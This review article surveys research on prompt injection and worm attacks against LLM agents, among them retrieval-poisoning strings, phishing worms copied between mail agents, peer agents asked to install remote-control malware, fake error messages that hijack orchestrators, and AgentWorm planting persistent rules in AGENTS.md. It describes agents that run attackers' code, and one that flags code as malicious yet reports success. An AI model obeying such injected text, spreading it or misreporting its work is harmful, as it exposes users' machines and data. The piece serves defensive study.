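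Chang and colleagues tested whether ordinary questions would retrieve malicious text planted in 11 standard document collections, ranging from about 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. Without special preparation, the text never appeared in the top five results. Plenty of genuine documents look more like an answer to a question about, say, expense claims than an instruction to the model does.

They report that the Morris II method, which puts a paragraph about the company at the top of the email, had almost no success in their setting. This fits the earlier results, where the method did about as well as chance while the assistant was reading a large share of a small mailbox.

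They treated being found and being obeyed as separate problems. One part of the malicious text carries the instructions. Another part, about ten tokens (words or parts of words) long, serves only to make the text rank highly for a chosen question. A computer program finds this short string by trying many candidates, checking which ones bring the text's embedding closer to the question's, and concentrating on similar candidates in the next round. The string needn't mean anything to a human reader.

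The attacker doesn't need to see the mailbox or the inside of the embedding model, because the provider's ordinary paid service returns the embeddings. The attack cost about $0.21 per question with OpenAI's model. On most of the collections, a string of five to ten tokens put the malicious text in the top five results almost every time. The attack was harder when many genuine documents closely matched the question. The size of the collection made no visible difference.

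The attacker needs to anticipate what the user will ask, but an approximate guess may be enough, since rewording the questions reduced retrieval by less than 10% on most collections. It also helps the attacker to know which embedding model the system uses. A string made for one small Qwen model worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model. Strings made for OpenAI's model transferred better, working an average of 74% of the time across the models tested.

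Chang and colleagues tried three defences at the search stage: rewording the user's question, filtering out unnatural text and hiding random words. Each failed once they adapted the attack. They didn't test systems that combine embeddings with another kind of search, or that use a second model to rerank the results. Either could weaken the attack, since a string written to score highly on one measure of relevance might score poorly on another.

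### Phishing links and copying instructions

Chang and colleagues then tested the complete attack on an email agent with tools for searching mail, looking up contacts, sending emails and running code. They used an Enron employee's mailbox and ten questions that another model had written from the employee's email history. For each question, they planted one malicious email. They repeated the tests five times with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, both from 2024.

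The phishing-worm test recorded separately whether the agent's outgoing email contained a phishing link and whether it contained the copying instruction. An email with only the link is ordinary phishing that reaches one more recipient, while the copying instruction could make the recipient's agent continue the attack. In the mass-mailing test, the injected text told the agent to send a phishing link to all the user's contacts.

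The table compares the most effective version of the attack with trials in which Chang and colleagues assumed the malicious email was already in the model's input. In the most effective version, the agent had to find the email, which repeated the user's question.

| Model and set-up | Phishing link in email | Copying instruction in email | Phishing link sent to all contacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
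| GPT-4o, agent had to find the email | 84% | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-4o, already in the input | 77% | 1% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini, agent had to find the email | 74% | 64% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini, already in the input | 87% | 83% | 44% |

GPT-4o readily sent phishing links but seldom copied the instruction. Chang and colleagues attribute this to its caution about openly harmful text, such as the word "worm" in the prompt. If so, the 18% might be partly due to the attackers' wording, and a blander prompt could succeed more often. GPT-4o mini was less cautious and copied the instruction in most trials.

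Some attack success rates were higher when the agent had to search for the email than in the supposedly ideal case. Chang and colleagues suggest that the email's closer match to the user's question also made the agent more likely to act on the injected instructions. With only ten questions, though, the smaller differences could be noise.

Simply putting the user's question at the top of the malicious email was less effective. The agents often rewrote the question before searching, and in the phishing-worm test the search then found the email only 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o mini. The optimised string brought this to 100% for both models. (A separate test, in which a team of agents ran a harmful script, is a case of code passed between agents.)

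These figures cover only one step in a worm's spread. Chang and colleagues checked what the outgoing email contained but did not test whether a second agent would find and obey it. The second agent might not find it, because the attacker chose the string to match a question that the first user would ask. The next user may ask about something else, and the string also has to survive the copying. At a copying rate of 18%, an agent would have to send about six emails for one to carry the instruction, and a second agent would still have to find that email.

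Mass mailing could make up for a low copying rate by reaching many more inboxes. But that test measured only whether the agent sent the emails and included the link, so it doesn't show how many recipients would click or how fast a worm would grow if each copy went to a user's whole address book.

### Closed tests and real mailboxes

All these systems were simplified. Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email client, Lee and Tiwari wrote their own documents and user requests, and Chang and colleagues planted emails in an old mailbox. A commercial email service might block the first message as spam or ask the user before sending anything. For the RAG version of Morris II to spread, the user would also have to send a draft with a strange block of text at the bottom. Attackers can make the copied prompt invisible, but Cohen and colleagues concede that a list of leaked secrets would still be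 visible.

The researchers had good reason to work in a laboratory, since a test on a live email service could have released a worm, but their results don't show how often such an attack would succeed elsewhere. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that Morris II demonstrated feasibility but wasn't a worm seen on public email systems. It also qualifies the term "zero-click", which Cohen and colleagues use because the victim doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The application must still store, retrieve and process the message automatically, and a system that leaves out one of these steps isn't vulnerable in the same way.

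Real products perform some of these steps. Cohen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that Microsoft's Copilot assistant automatically indexed incoming messages and used them when it wrote new ones. Chang and colleagues point to EchoLeak, a vulnerability catalogued in 2025 that let a poisoned email extract confidential data without any action by the user. EchoLeak involved injection and data theft, but not copying from one agent to the next.

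Two later studies claim to have closed more of the gap. *AgentWorm* reports an attack on a widely used agent platform and claims to be the first to demonstrate the whole chain, from infection to repeated spread, in a production-scale system. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) claims to demonstrate a worm that spreads between several production frameworks without human involvement. Both attacks store the harmful text in files. If an agent loads such a file every time it starts, the attacker no longer has to guess what the user will ask.

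## When a fellow agent asks for malware to be installed

The phishing attacks worked only when an agent obeyed text from another agent. None of those experiments tested whether the same agent would obey a person as often. If models obey other agents more often than they obey users, an attacker who controls one agent in a team could get the others to do things they would refuse to do for a user.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model that refuses to install malware when the instruction comes from a user or a document will install it when another agent asks. They concluded that many models will, but the figures changed a great deal between versions of the paper, and the latest ones support a narrower claim.

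### Three ways to deliver one command

The researchers built simple agents that could run commands in a shell, and delivered a malicious command to each model in three ways.

In the direct attack, the command was in the user's message. In the document attack, the user asked an ordinary question and the agent searched a document collection for the answer. One document contained the command in tiny white text on a white background, which a person wouldn't notice but the software would extract with the rest of the text. The researchers arranged the text so that the search was likely to find it, which avoided the retrieval problem that Chang and colleagues studied.

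The peer attack used two agents. The first answered questions about documents, and the second had shell access and carried out operations for other agents. The test was whether the second agent would run the command when the first sent it. In an earlier version of the paper, the first agent got the command from a poisoned document, so it was an infected agent or an unwitting relay, not one that an attacker had planted.

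The command contained an encoded program, which the agent had to decode and start in the background. The program then connected to the attacker's machine and gave the attacker remote control of the computer. An attack counted as successful only if the agent installed the program and the program ran. "Takeover" is therefore an accurate word, although every computer was an isolated virtual machine.

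For the latest version, from May 2026, the researchers wrote six prompts by combining two messages with three forms of the command. One message demanded immediate action without confirmation and replaced some letters with digits to get past filters. The other told the model to disregard what it knew about the user's topic and not to answer until it had run the command. The researchers tried each prompt once on each model in each of the three conditions, for 18 attempts per model.

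The 18 models included Anthropic's Claude 4 models, several of OpenAI's GPT-4 models, Google's Gemini 2.0 and 2.5, and freely available models such as Llama and Qwen. All date from 2024 or 2025, so the results are weak evidence about the models companies use now.

### Models that failed and attempts that succeeded

The earlier version covered 17 models and used a single prompt. Seven models (41.2%) ran the malware after the direct attack, nine (52.9%) after the document attack and 14 (82.4%) after the peer attack. In the latest version, 17 of 18 models (94.4%) ran it after the direct attack, 15 (83.3%) after the document attack and all 18 after the peer attack.

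The rise comes largely from how Lupinacci and colleagues counted. In the newer version, they tried six prompts and called a model vulnerable if any of them worked. With the earlier version's prompt, the document attack succeeded on the same nine models as before, and the extra prompts account for the other six models.

The share of models that fail at least once grows with the number of attempts, even if the share of attempts that succeed stays the same. A model that runs the malware one time in six on average has about a two-in-three chance of failing at least once in six independent attempts. Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model to resist all three attacks in the earlier version. In the latest version it counts as vulnerable to all three, although the direct and document attacks each worked on it only once in six attempts.

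The table counts attempts instead, using the paper's detailed results. For every model except GPT-4o, it shows how many of the six prompts got the model to run the malware. The models that best resisted the direct attack are listed first.

| Model | Direct | Document | Peer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3 | 0 | 5 |
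| GPT-4.1 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Magistral Medium | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Large | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Mistral Small | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (modified to use tools) | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Devstral 24B | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Qwen3 14B | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 6 | 6 |

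Overall, about 74% of direct attempts succeeded, compared with 58% of document attempts and just over 80% of peer attempts. The peer attack's lead over the direct attack is now less than ten percentage points, down from 41 in the earlier version, which counted models rather than attempts. The peer attack worked more often than the direct attack on fewer than half of the models.

The models that were most cautious with users ran the malware much more often when another agent asked. Llama 4 never ran it for a user but ran it four times out of six for another agent. The two Claude models together went from three times out of 12 to nine. Most of the other models showed little caution even with users, so a request from another agent could not make much difference.

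Even a count of attempts doesn't show where an attack stopped. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise judging prompt injection by a single yes or no, because it doesn't give system designers the information they need. A failed peer attack could mean that the first agent never passed on the command or that the second agent refused it, and these call for different fixes.

### Whether trust explains the results

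Lupinacci and colleagues think the results occur because models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and apply looser rules to them than to people. They call this "AI agent privilege escalation", after the security term for an intruder gaining more permissions than they should have. In the earlier version, they argued that the agents' internal structure was the same in all three tests, so trust between agents was the only relevant difference.

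But the attacks differed in wording as well as in source. The user's message and the hidden text both surrounded the command with urgent or manipulative language. In the paper's example, the second agent in the peer attack received the bare command. A cautious model might refuse a command surrounded by such language because it looks like an attack, and accept a bare one because it looks like routine work, whoever sent it.

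Wording seems to matter at least as much as the sender. In direct attempts, the message with digits in place of letters succeeded 61% of the time, and the models flagged the command as malicious half the time. The other message succeeded 87% of the time, and the models flagged it only 11% of the time. A user who sent the second message therefore succeeded slightly more often than a fellow agent did on average.

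A second difference is context. An agent that finds an order to run a program in a document about holiday policy, for example, can see that the order is out of place, but the agent with the shell sees only the order. Splitting a job between agents can therefore remove the clue that would have exposed the attack, even if neither agent especially trusts the other. Missing clues can't be the whole explanation, however, because in 11 of the direct attempts the model identified the command as malicious and ran it anyway.

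The agents' standing instructions also differed. All of them told the model to work "efficiently and securely", but only those for the second agent in the peer attack said that other agents would call on it to complete operations. The owner had in effect told it to take orders from other agents, so it may have obeyed because of that instruction rather than a general tendency to trust its peers.

Safety training could also explain the pattern. Developers have mostly trained models to refuse harmful requests from people, so models may have had little training in refusing other agents, as Lupinacci and colleagues suggest. The table is consistent with this, since the models that most often refused users showed the largest gap. But the wording explanation predicts the same gap, because the better a model is at spotting suspicious text, the further its refusal rate can fall when the text is plain.

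The models did distinguish between sources. Llama 3.3 obeyed the user every time, the other agent five times out of six, and the document never. Devstral behaved almost the same way, so both models treated a request from another agent much more like a user's order than like text in a document.

The smaller differences are hard to interpret because they may be due to chance. When the researchers changed the message around the command but kept the command itself, the outcome changed in about a third of the 54 comparisons. The change should have made no difference to the second agent if it received only the bare command. Either the first agent passed on some of the message, or the same model often gave different answers to the same request.

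A better test would give one agent the same command and standing instructions, change only whether the sender is labelled as a user, a document or another agent, and repeat each trial many times. The result would help developers choose a defence. If the cause is training, they can train models on requests from other agents, but if it is missing context, the first agent would need to pass on where the command came from. *ACIArena* by An, Li and colleagues (2026) proposes a common benchmark for a wider class of attacks, in which a compromised agent exploits the trust between agents to spread malicious instructions.

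### Agents with limited tools

A shell can do almost anything, so an agent with a shell is an easy target. Lupinacci and colleagues therefore repeated the attacks on three models with narrower tools. The first tool was meant only to check whether another computer responds on the network, but it passed its input to the shell without inspecting it, so an attacker could add a second command after the computer's address.

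The direct and document attacks still worked on all three models. The peer attack, in which the request comes from a fellow agent, failed on all three because the second agent picked out the address it needed and ignored the rest. The researchers put this down to the lack of manipulative text aimed at the second agent, which again suggests that the wording accounts for some of the effect they attribute to trust.

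They then gave the agents a file-search tool that can itself start other programs. This time the peer attack succeeded on all three models. Lupinacci and colleagues call the underlying flaw "capability implies permission": an agent carries out an operation because it has a tool for it. The agent doesn't have to trust anyone for this to happen. An owner therefore has to know everything a tool can do, since the file-search tool looks as harmless as the network tool.

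In about 90% of the peer attempts, the system still produced the output it was supposed to, so the user would usually have noticed nothing. An attacker who distributes a planted agent would have further advantages, because they could choose a model known to comply and write standing instructions that play down security.

### Noticing that a source lies

An agent can also do harm by giving a false report that another agent relies on. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether models notice an agent that does this. It also covers an experiment in which agents with conflicting tasks sabotaged each other.

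In each trial, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a situation it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scouts, which were scripts rather than models. Each scout reported part of the truth, and their reports overlapped. One scout lied at a fixed rate about things that affected the decision. Nobody warned the listener that a source might be unreliable.

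The overlap made it possible to catch the liar. For example, one scout might report that the northern road is clear while two others who can also see it report a traffic jam. A single disagreement could be a mistake, but the listener should start to ignore a scout that keeps contradicting the others. Anthropic compared the models with two simple strategies. One always averaged all the reports, while the other ignored the liar as soon as its reports had contradicted those of two other scouts.

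Newer models came closer to the second strategy. In the routing task, Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models, stayed near 85% accuracy as the liar lied more often, while the mid-sized Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. If every decision was between two routes, guessing would have scored about 50%, so the weakest result was only modestly better than chance. Anthropic reports the same ordering of models across four scenarios, but it tested only its own models.

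These results are more hopeful than those of the malware experiment because they suggest that models are getting better at judging their sources. But they don't show that a newer model would refuse a fellow agent's request to install malware. The listener had many chances to compare reports, and the liar kept lying at the same rate. A malicious agent could give honest reports for weeks and then make one harmful request, and the other agents would have no earlier contradictions to learn from. An agent with no memory of earlier jobs also couldn't know who had been reliable in them.

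Making agents more suspicious of each other would also make them more likely to reject correct information. In another of Anthropic's tests, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong option, and facts that only individual agents held pointed to the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, even though a single agent with all the facts was almost always right. To do well, an agent had to speak up against the apparent consensus and the others had to believe it. An agent that contradicts the rest may therefore be the only one that knows the decisive fact, rather than a liar.

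## Malicious code passed along by agents that mean no harm

In the malware experiment, one agent told another to run a command. An attacker can get the same result even if no agent is hostile and the user only asks to see a file. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) showed that a team of ordinary agents may run an attacker's program because one of them accurately reports what it has read.

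The attacker in this study controls none of the agents and can't message them. The attacker can only put hostile content in a file or on a web page that the agents might open.

### A false error message

Agents in a team send the orchestrator data, which is the content the user wants, and metadata, which is everything that helps the orchestrator decide what to do next, such as status reports and error messages. Both usually arrive as text, so an attacker can write data that looks like metadata.

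Suppose a user asks to see a saved email attachment, and the orchestrator sends a file agent to read it. The attachment begins with a fake error message saying that the file can only be viewed by running it as a program. The rest of the file is the attacker's program. The file agent returns both, and the orchestrator concludes that the read failed and that running the file will solve the problem. It tells a third agent to run the file, and the program gives the attacker remote control of the computer.

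A good orchestrator should read error messages and try another approach, and genuine ones often suggest a fix. The attack exploits this behavior. Triedman and colleagues compare it to laundering, because the orchestrator receives the attacker's request as a trusted agent's report. In the web-page version, a page first gets the agents to download the file.

The researchers call the attack control-flow hijacking and define it by the order in which agents act. A run of the system is a list of actions, and the result of each action helps determine which agent acts next. The attack succeeds if, after an agent processes the hostile document, the next actions are the ones the attacker chose. Under this definition, an attack can succeed without any agent adopting a harmful goal.

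### Three frameworks and four models

Triedman and colleagues tested AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building teams of agents. They ran AutoGen in three arrangements. Magentic-One has an orchestrator that keeps a written record of the task, Selector has an orchestrator without that record, and in Round Robin the agents take turns in a fixed order. They used two versions each of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, all from 2024, so the success rates are out of date.

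For each combination of model and arrangement, the researchers paired three styles of false error with two wordings of the user's request and ran each pair ten times. They altered the agent to record any attempt to run the hostile program and stop before running it, and they counted each recorded attempt as a successful attack.

The table shows how often the attack succeeded when it started from a web page. The last column gives the average for each row.

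| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 67% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | 70% |
| AutoGen, Round Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 77% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | not tested | not tested | 53% |
| MetaGPT | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 49% |

The published averages range from 45% to 64%, lower than in the table. The published AutoGen averages for web pages match the per-model results for local files, and vice versa, so the two sets seem to have been swapped.

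How often the agents ran the program depended on the attack's route and the model. With GPT-4o, MetaGPT ran it in 90% of trials when the attack came from a web page, but in only 8% when the user asked for a file already on the computer. In AutoGen, GPT-4o ran the program from a local file in at least 87% of trials, while Gemini 1.5 Flash did so in at most 20%.

The researchers also tried the attack in other formats on AutoGen. A web page that held both the false error and the program worked about 20% of the time. A screenshot of the original web page, with no text for software to extract, worked about 30% of the time. They also filmed themselves reading the attack text aloud, and the agents occasionally ran the program after transcribing the recording.

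Triedman and colleagues also tested theft of personal data in CrewAI. The attack required the agents to compile a profile of the user, download a script and send the profile to the attacker, and it succeeded in 3% to 65% of trials. It succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with GPT-4o mini, whichever of the two models ran the other agents. The researchers suggest that a more capable orchestrator completes multi-step attacks more reliably.

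### Comparison with ordinary prompt injection

As a baseline, the researchers tried three prompt injections from earlier work, which led to code execution in at most 1% of trials. They also had the user ask openly for the malicious program. GPT-4o never ran it at the user's request, but did run it in 58% to 90% of trials with the hostile web page. GPT-4o mini ran it for the user 6% of the time, and the two Gemini models about 40%.

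Triedman and colleagues therefore present hijacking as a new kind of attack, distinct from prompt injection, but the false error is also a prompt injection in the broad sense. It differs from older injections in offering the model a way to finish its task instead of telling it to abandon the task. Three older wordings failed in the baseline, which is only weak evidence that the agents resist prompt injection in general.

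The study also didn't test the same hostile file on an agent working alone, so it doesn't show how much of the danger comes from having a team. Chang and colleagues did compare the two, though they reworded their attack for the team. A poisoned email got a single GPT-4o agent to run malicious code in 2% to 4% of trials, but a team of GPT-4o agents ran it in up to 80%. The reason may be that the agent that ran the code saw only a request from a trusted teammate.

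### Refusals that ended in execution

Some agents recognised the danger, but the team still ran the program. In one CrewAI run, the system reasoned that executing the file might be unsafe and looked for a safe way to read it. It made a harmless dummy file and practised on that, then noticed that the user had asked for a different file, so it went back to the original and ran the attacker's program.

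In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code. The file agent then wrote a malicious program with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent noted in the code that it was malicious but told the orchestrator that the job had succeeded. The orchestrator then ordered the coding agent to run the code.

When one agent refuses a task, the team stops only if the orchestrator treats the refusal as a reason to stop. An orchestrator that tries to work around every failure may try to work around the refusal too. Warnings can also get lost between agents. If a coding agent puts a warning in a code comment but reports only success, the orchestrator has no reason to look further.

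These runs show that testing each agent separately can miss the problem. A tester who watched only the AutoGen coding agent would have recorded a correct refusal. The runs are anecdotes, though, and don't show how often a successful attack involved a refusal.

In one accident, the user asked an AutoGen team to describe a harmless file that was in the same folder as several attack files. After finishing the task, the agents explored the folder, found one of the attack files and ran it.

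### The confused deputy

Triedman and colleagues identify their attack as a case of the confused deputy, an old computer security problem in which a trusted program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers.

Tymshare's customers used a compiler that kept usage statistics in its own folder, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The folder also held the company's billing records. Customers could tell the compiler where to save some optional output, and one customer gave the name of the billing file. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write to that file and let it overwrite the records.

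Hardy concluded that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from Tymshare and some from the customer, and no way to indicate which it was using. His solution was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the customer had none for the billing records.

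*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which agents differ from the compiler. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and vary by chance. Authority is spread over people, companies, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document or email, whereas the compiler's customer had to make it explicitly. In one example, a user allows an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, where one email asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user allowed only reading. The payment service accepts the finance agent's login and pays.

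Who exactly lacks the authority matters for defence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy attack more narrowly. The attack occurs when a user isn't permitted to access a resource but an agent is, and the agent uses its own permission to serve the user. For example, an employee who can't open the salary database gets an agent to read it out.

The false error doesn't fit this definition, because the user owns the computer and may run any program on it. The person who lacks permission is the file's author, who isn't a user of the system. Limiting an agent to what its user may do would therefore protect the salaries but not stop the hijacking.

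### Whether a relay is a malicious agent

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes two attacks that open the front door of a smart home, where one agent searches the web and another controls the lock. In the first, the attacker plants a search agent with hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the door. In the second, the search agent is benign but becomes infected when it reads a web page containing the same instruction. In both cases, the lock agent receives the same request from the search agent.

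The file agent that returned the false error is only a relay, because the hostile content didn't change its behaviour. It read a file and reported the contents, as it would have done with any other file. The orchestrator is harder to classify. It acted as an infected agent for one step, because the content led it to have the file run, but it was still trying to show the user the file and never took on the attacker's aim.

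Looking for a malicious agent would therefore not help much. An owner who replaced the file agent would get another that reported the same false error. Reid and colleagues note that the failure depends on the receiving agent treating a request as sanctioned, which suggests checking requests when that agent receives them. They also describe a variant in which an agent that lacks a permission launches a new agent that has it and delegates the forbidden action to the new agent. Restricting each agent's permissions is not enough if an agent can create others with more permissions than it has.

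### From exposed agents to powerful ones

The agents with the most power often have no contact with the outside world. An owner might let one agent browse the web and let only another, which takes requests from its teammates, run commands. *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (Liang, Yin and colleagues, December 2025) tested whether hostile content could travel from the browsing agent to the one that runs commands through several agents in between.

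In initial tests, two existing attacks worked on single agents up to 77% of the time but never got any of three multi-agent systems to do something harmful, such as delete a file. The comparison isn't quite fair, because an attack on a single agent could count as a success if the agent only clicked on a pop-up. In one multi-agent system, the browsing agent accepted the harmful instruction, but the instruction didn't get any further.

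The new attack is designed for an attacker who can't see the agents' messages, memory or models and doesn't know how the team is organised. The attacker can put content on web pages or in documents that an exposed agent may read, send requests to the system and see its final answers. This access is realistic for a public service but less so for a private system on somebody's laptop.

The attacker first maps the team by sending several requests. Each combines an ordinary task with a survey in which every agent should state its role and which agents it works with. Another model then merges the answers into a map. Liang and colleagues scored these maps at 0.94 on average, where 1 would mean every agent and connection was correct, so keeping a team's structure secret gave it little protection.

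The attacker then uses the map to choose a route. The researchers gave each agent i a contamination level T between 0 (clean) and 1 (fully contaminated), and updated it at each step t:

I_i(t) = (average T of the agents that send to i, at step t − 1)^p

T_i(t) = T_i(t − 1) + (1 − T_i(t − 1)) × I_i(t)

The exponent p is greater than 1, which weakens the influence of slightly contaminated agents. With p = 1.4, for example, if a clean agent hears from one fully contaminated agent and one clean one, its contamination rises to 0.38 after one step. If the two senders stay the same, it reaches 0.61 after the second step. The attacker picks the route with the highest total contamination, giving less weight to agents further from the start.

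Finally, the attacker wraps the harmful instruction in layers, one for each agent on the route. Each layer looks like normal work for that agent and includes an instruction to pass the rest to the next agent.

### How the team's structure affects the attack

Liang and colleagues ran the attack on three frameworks with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and arranged the agents in five topologies. The target was an agent that could change files and run commands but communicated only with other agents. The injected instructions were either harmful, such as deleting files, or harmless but irrelevant to the task. Depending on the set-up, the target carried out the instruction in 40% to 78% of runs. The table averages these results over the frameworks and models.

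| Topology | How the agents are connected | Harmless instruction | Harmful instruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Star | All through one central agent | 67% | 61% |
| Tree | In a hierarchy | 65% | 57% |
| Ring | In a closed loop | 61% | 53% |
| Chain | In a line | 59% | 49% |
| Mesh | By many overlapping links | 55% | 48% |

The star and tree topologies were the most vulnerable. Liang and colleagues attribute this to the central agents in both, which relay the instruction with little loss. Distance may also play a part, because the instruction had to pass through five agents in the chain but could reach the target through the hub in the star. But distance can't explain everything, because the mesh had the lowest success rate even though its shortest route had only two agents in between. The choice of model mattered slightly more than the topology. The average success rate was about 50%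 for GPT-4o and 66% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Without the map, the attacker could only spread the instruction widely, and success rates mostly fell to around 20% for harmless instructions and below 10% for harmful ones. Part of the drop may come from the wording rather than the route, because an attacker without the map also doesn't know the agents' roles and can't tailor the instruction to them.

It is less clear that the contamination formula describes what makes an attack succeed, because how well the text survives doesn't seem to determine whether the last agent acts on it. When the researchers spread an instruction widely, the last agent in the chain received text very close in meaning to the original (0.90, where 1 is identical), while the target in the star received something quite different (0.22). Yet widespread attacks did no better in the chain than in the star.

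The researchers also attacked two widely used applications: GPT-Researcher, which writes research reports, and TradingAgents, which recommends whether to buy or sell shares. They counted an attack as successful if it produced a biased report or trading recommendation; it did not have to execute code. They report success in 17 of 20 scenarios (85%), but they allowed up to ten rounds of refining the attack in each scenario, and only 17 of the 98 rounds succeeded (about 17%). In one scenario, TradingAgents stored a contaminated analysis in its memory, which influenced its later decision about an unrelated share.

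Two of the three failures happened because the contaminated text was saved to a file that no agent read again. In the third, the attacker could reach the system only through numerical market data, and the software's processing left little room for an instruction.

### Checking the source and checking the action

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called T-Guard, which tries to catch contaminated content where it enters. Software takes a screenshot of the web page, extracts and summarises the visible text, and compares this summary with the exposed agent's. If the two differ too much, T-Guard lowers that agent's trust level and uses the contamination formula to lower the trust levels of the agents around it. Agents with low trust are blocked from risky actions such as changing important files.

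T-Guard reportedly blocked 94.8% of attacks, but that figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. The success rate was 48.4% without T-Guard and 5.2% with it, so T-Guard prevented about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The test covered only Magentic-One with GPT-4o. T-Guard may also struggle with a visible false error, because if an agent reports the error accurately, there is no mismatch to detect. In the prototype, each agent also looks up its own restrictions in a shared file, which works only if a hijacked agent can't bypass the lookup or edit the file.

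A different approach is to assume that some agent will be fooled, and to have ordinary software check each action before it happens. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team in which a researcher agent gathers information, a validator approves or rejects the task, and an executor carries it out on a database. They then replaced the validator with a program that approved everything. The executor carried out every unsafe task when there were no further checks, but none when software checked each action.

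The executor's software checked the approval for a valid digital signature and checked the action against a list of what the task allowed. When the attacker had the signing key, the signature check made no difference, but the list check stopped every unsafe action.

The researchers took the list in the main experiment from the same labels they used to score the results, so a perfect score shows only that the software enforced the list. They repeated the test with a list they wrote by hand without the labels, and again no unsafe task got through. But the two lists agreed on all 60 tasks, and real tasks may be harder to classify in advance.

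Safin and colleagues also tested a working validator with a forged approval hidden in a document that the researcher agent retrieved. The validator, which ran on the open model Gemma 4, never approved an unsafe task, even without the other checks. But the forgery also made it reject about half of the legitimate tasks. A filter that removed false claims of approval cut that share to 7%. With the filter, the validator approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the executor's checks stopped them.

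If the user had asked only to read a file, a list of allowed actions would stop the original attack, because the list wouldn't include running programs. Coding tasks are harder to protect because the agents may have to run the files they work on. The list would then have to allow some code to run, and the owner would depend on a sandbox to limit what a hostile program could do.

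## AgentWorm: infected skills, links and configuration files

In *ClawWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built an attack that takes over a configuration file that the victim's software loads at every start. It therefore lasts much longer than an attack that uses a false error message, which hijacks a team of agents for one task.

The first version of the paper reported a success rate of 64.5% over 1,800 trials with four models. A revised version renamed the attack AgentWorm, added a fifth model and reported a success rate of 63% over 2,250 trials.

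### OpenClaw

The worm targets OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that runs on its owner's computer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*, Peter Steinberger launched it in 2025 as Clawdbot, and it became Moltbot before taking its current name in January 2026. The owner picks a language model and talks to the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The agent can run shell commands, browse the web and edit files.

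An OpenClaw agent keeps running between tasks and can join group chats with other people and their agents. Two agents can therefore interact even if neither owner intended to build a multi-agent system.

Several of these files determine how the agent behaves. AGENTS.md holds its working rules, SOUL.md its personality and values, and MEMORY.md what it has learned. The agent can edit these files, which is how it remembers its owner's preferences. Anyone who can persuade the agent to edit them can therefore influence all its later work.

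Owners can add skills from ClawHub, a marketplace where any user can publish. In February 2026, The Hacker News' *OpenClaw Integrates VirusTotal Scanning to Detect Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that ClawHub had begun checking every skill with VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service. ClawHub blocks skills that the scanner flags as malicious, puts a warning on suspicious ones and approves the rest automatically. It rescans skills daily in case a clean one changes. OpenClaw's maintainers called the scan "not a silver bullet" because a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through.

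### Persistence, execution and propagation

An AgentWorm infection has three phases. In the first, persistence, an infected agent persuades another agent to add the worm's text to its own AGENTS.md. One part of the text goes in the list of things to do when a session starts, and the other becomes a rule for group chats.

In the execution phase, the victim's software restarts and loads the file. The model reads the attacker's steps among its owner's and carries them out, which runs the payload. In the propagation phase, the group-chat rule makes the agent send the worm to others whenever they can see it reply or use a tool.

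In one recorded trial, an agent called Bob received a request to add some set-up steps to its file and treated it as routine administration. Within ninety seconds of Bob's edit, a newcomer called Carol said hello in the chat, and Bob welcomed Carol and asked it to make the same edit, without any further order from the attacker.

The researchers tried three payloads. The reconnaissance payload collected details that identify the computer, and the resource payload wasted computing power. The remote-control payload fetched further instructions from a web address, so an attacker could change what infected agents do without infecting them again.

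To start the attack, someone must be able to post in a chat, publish a skill or run a web page, but they don't need access to the victim's computer.

### A link, a skill or a direct request

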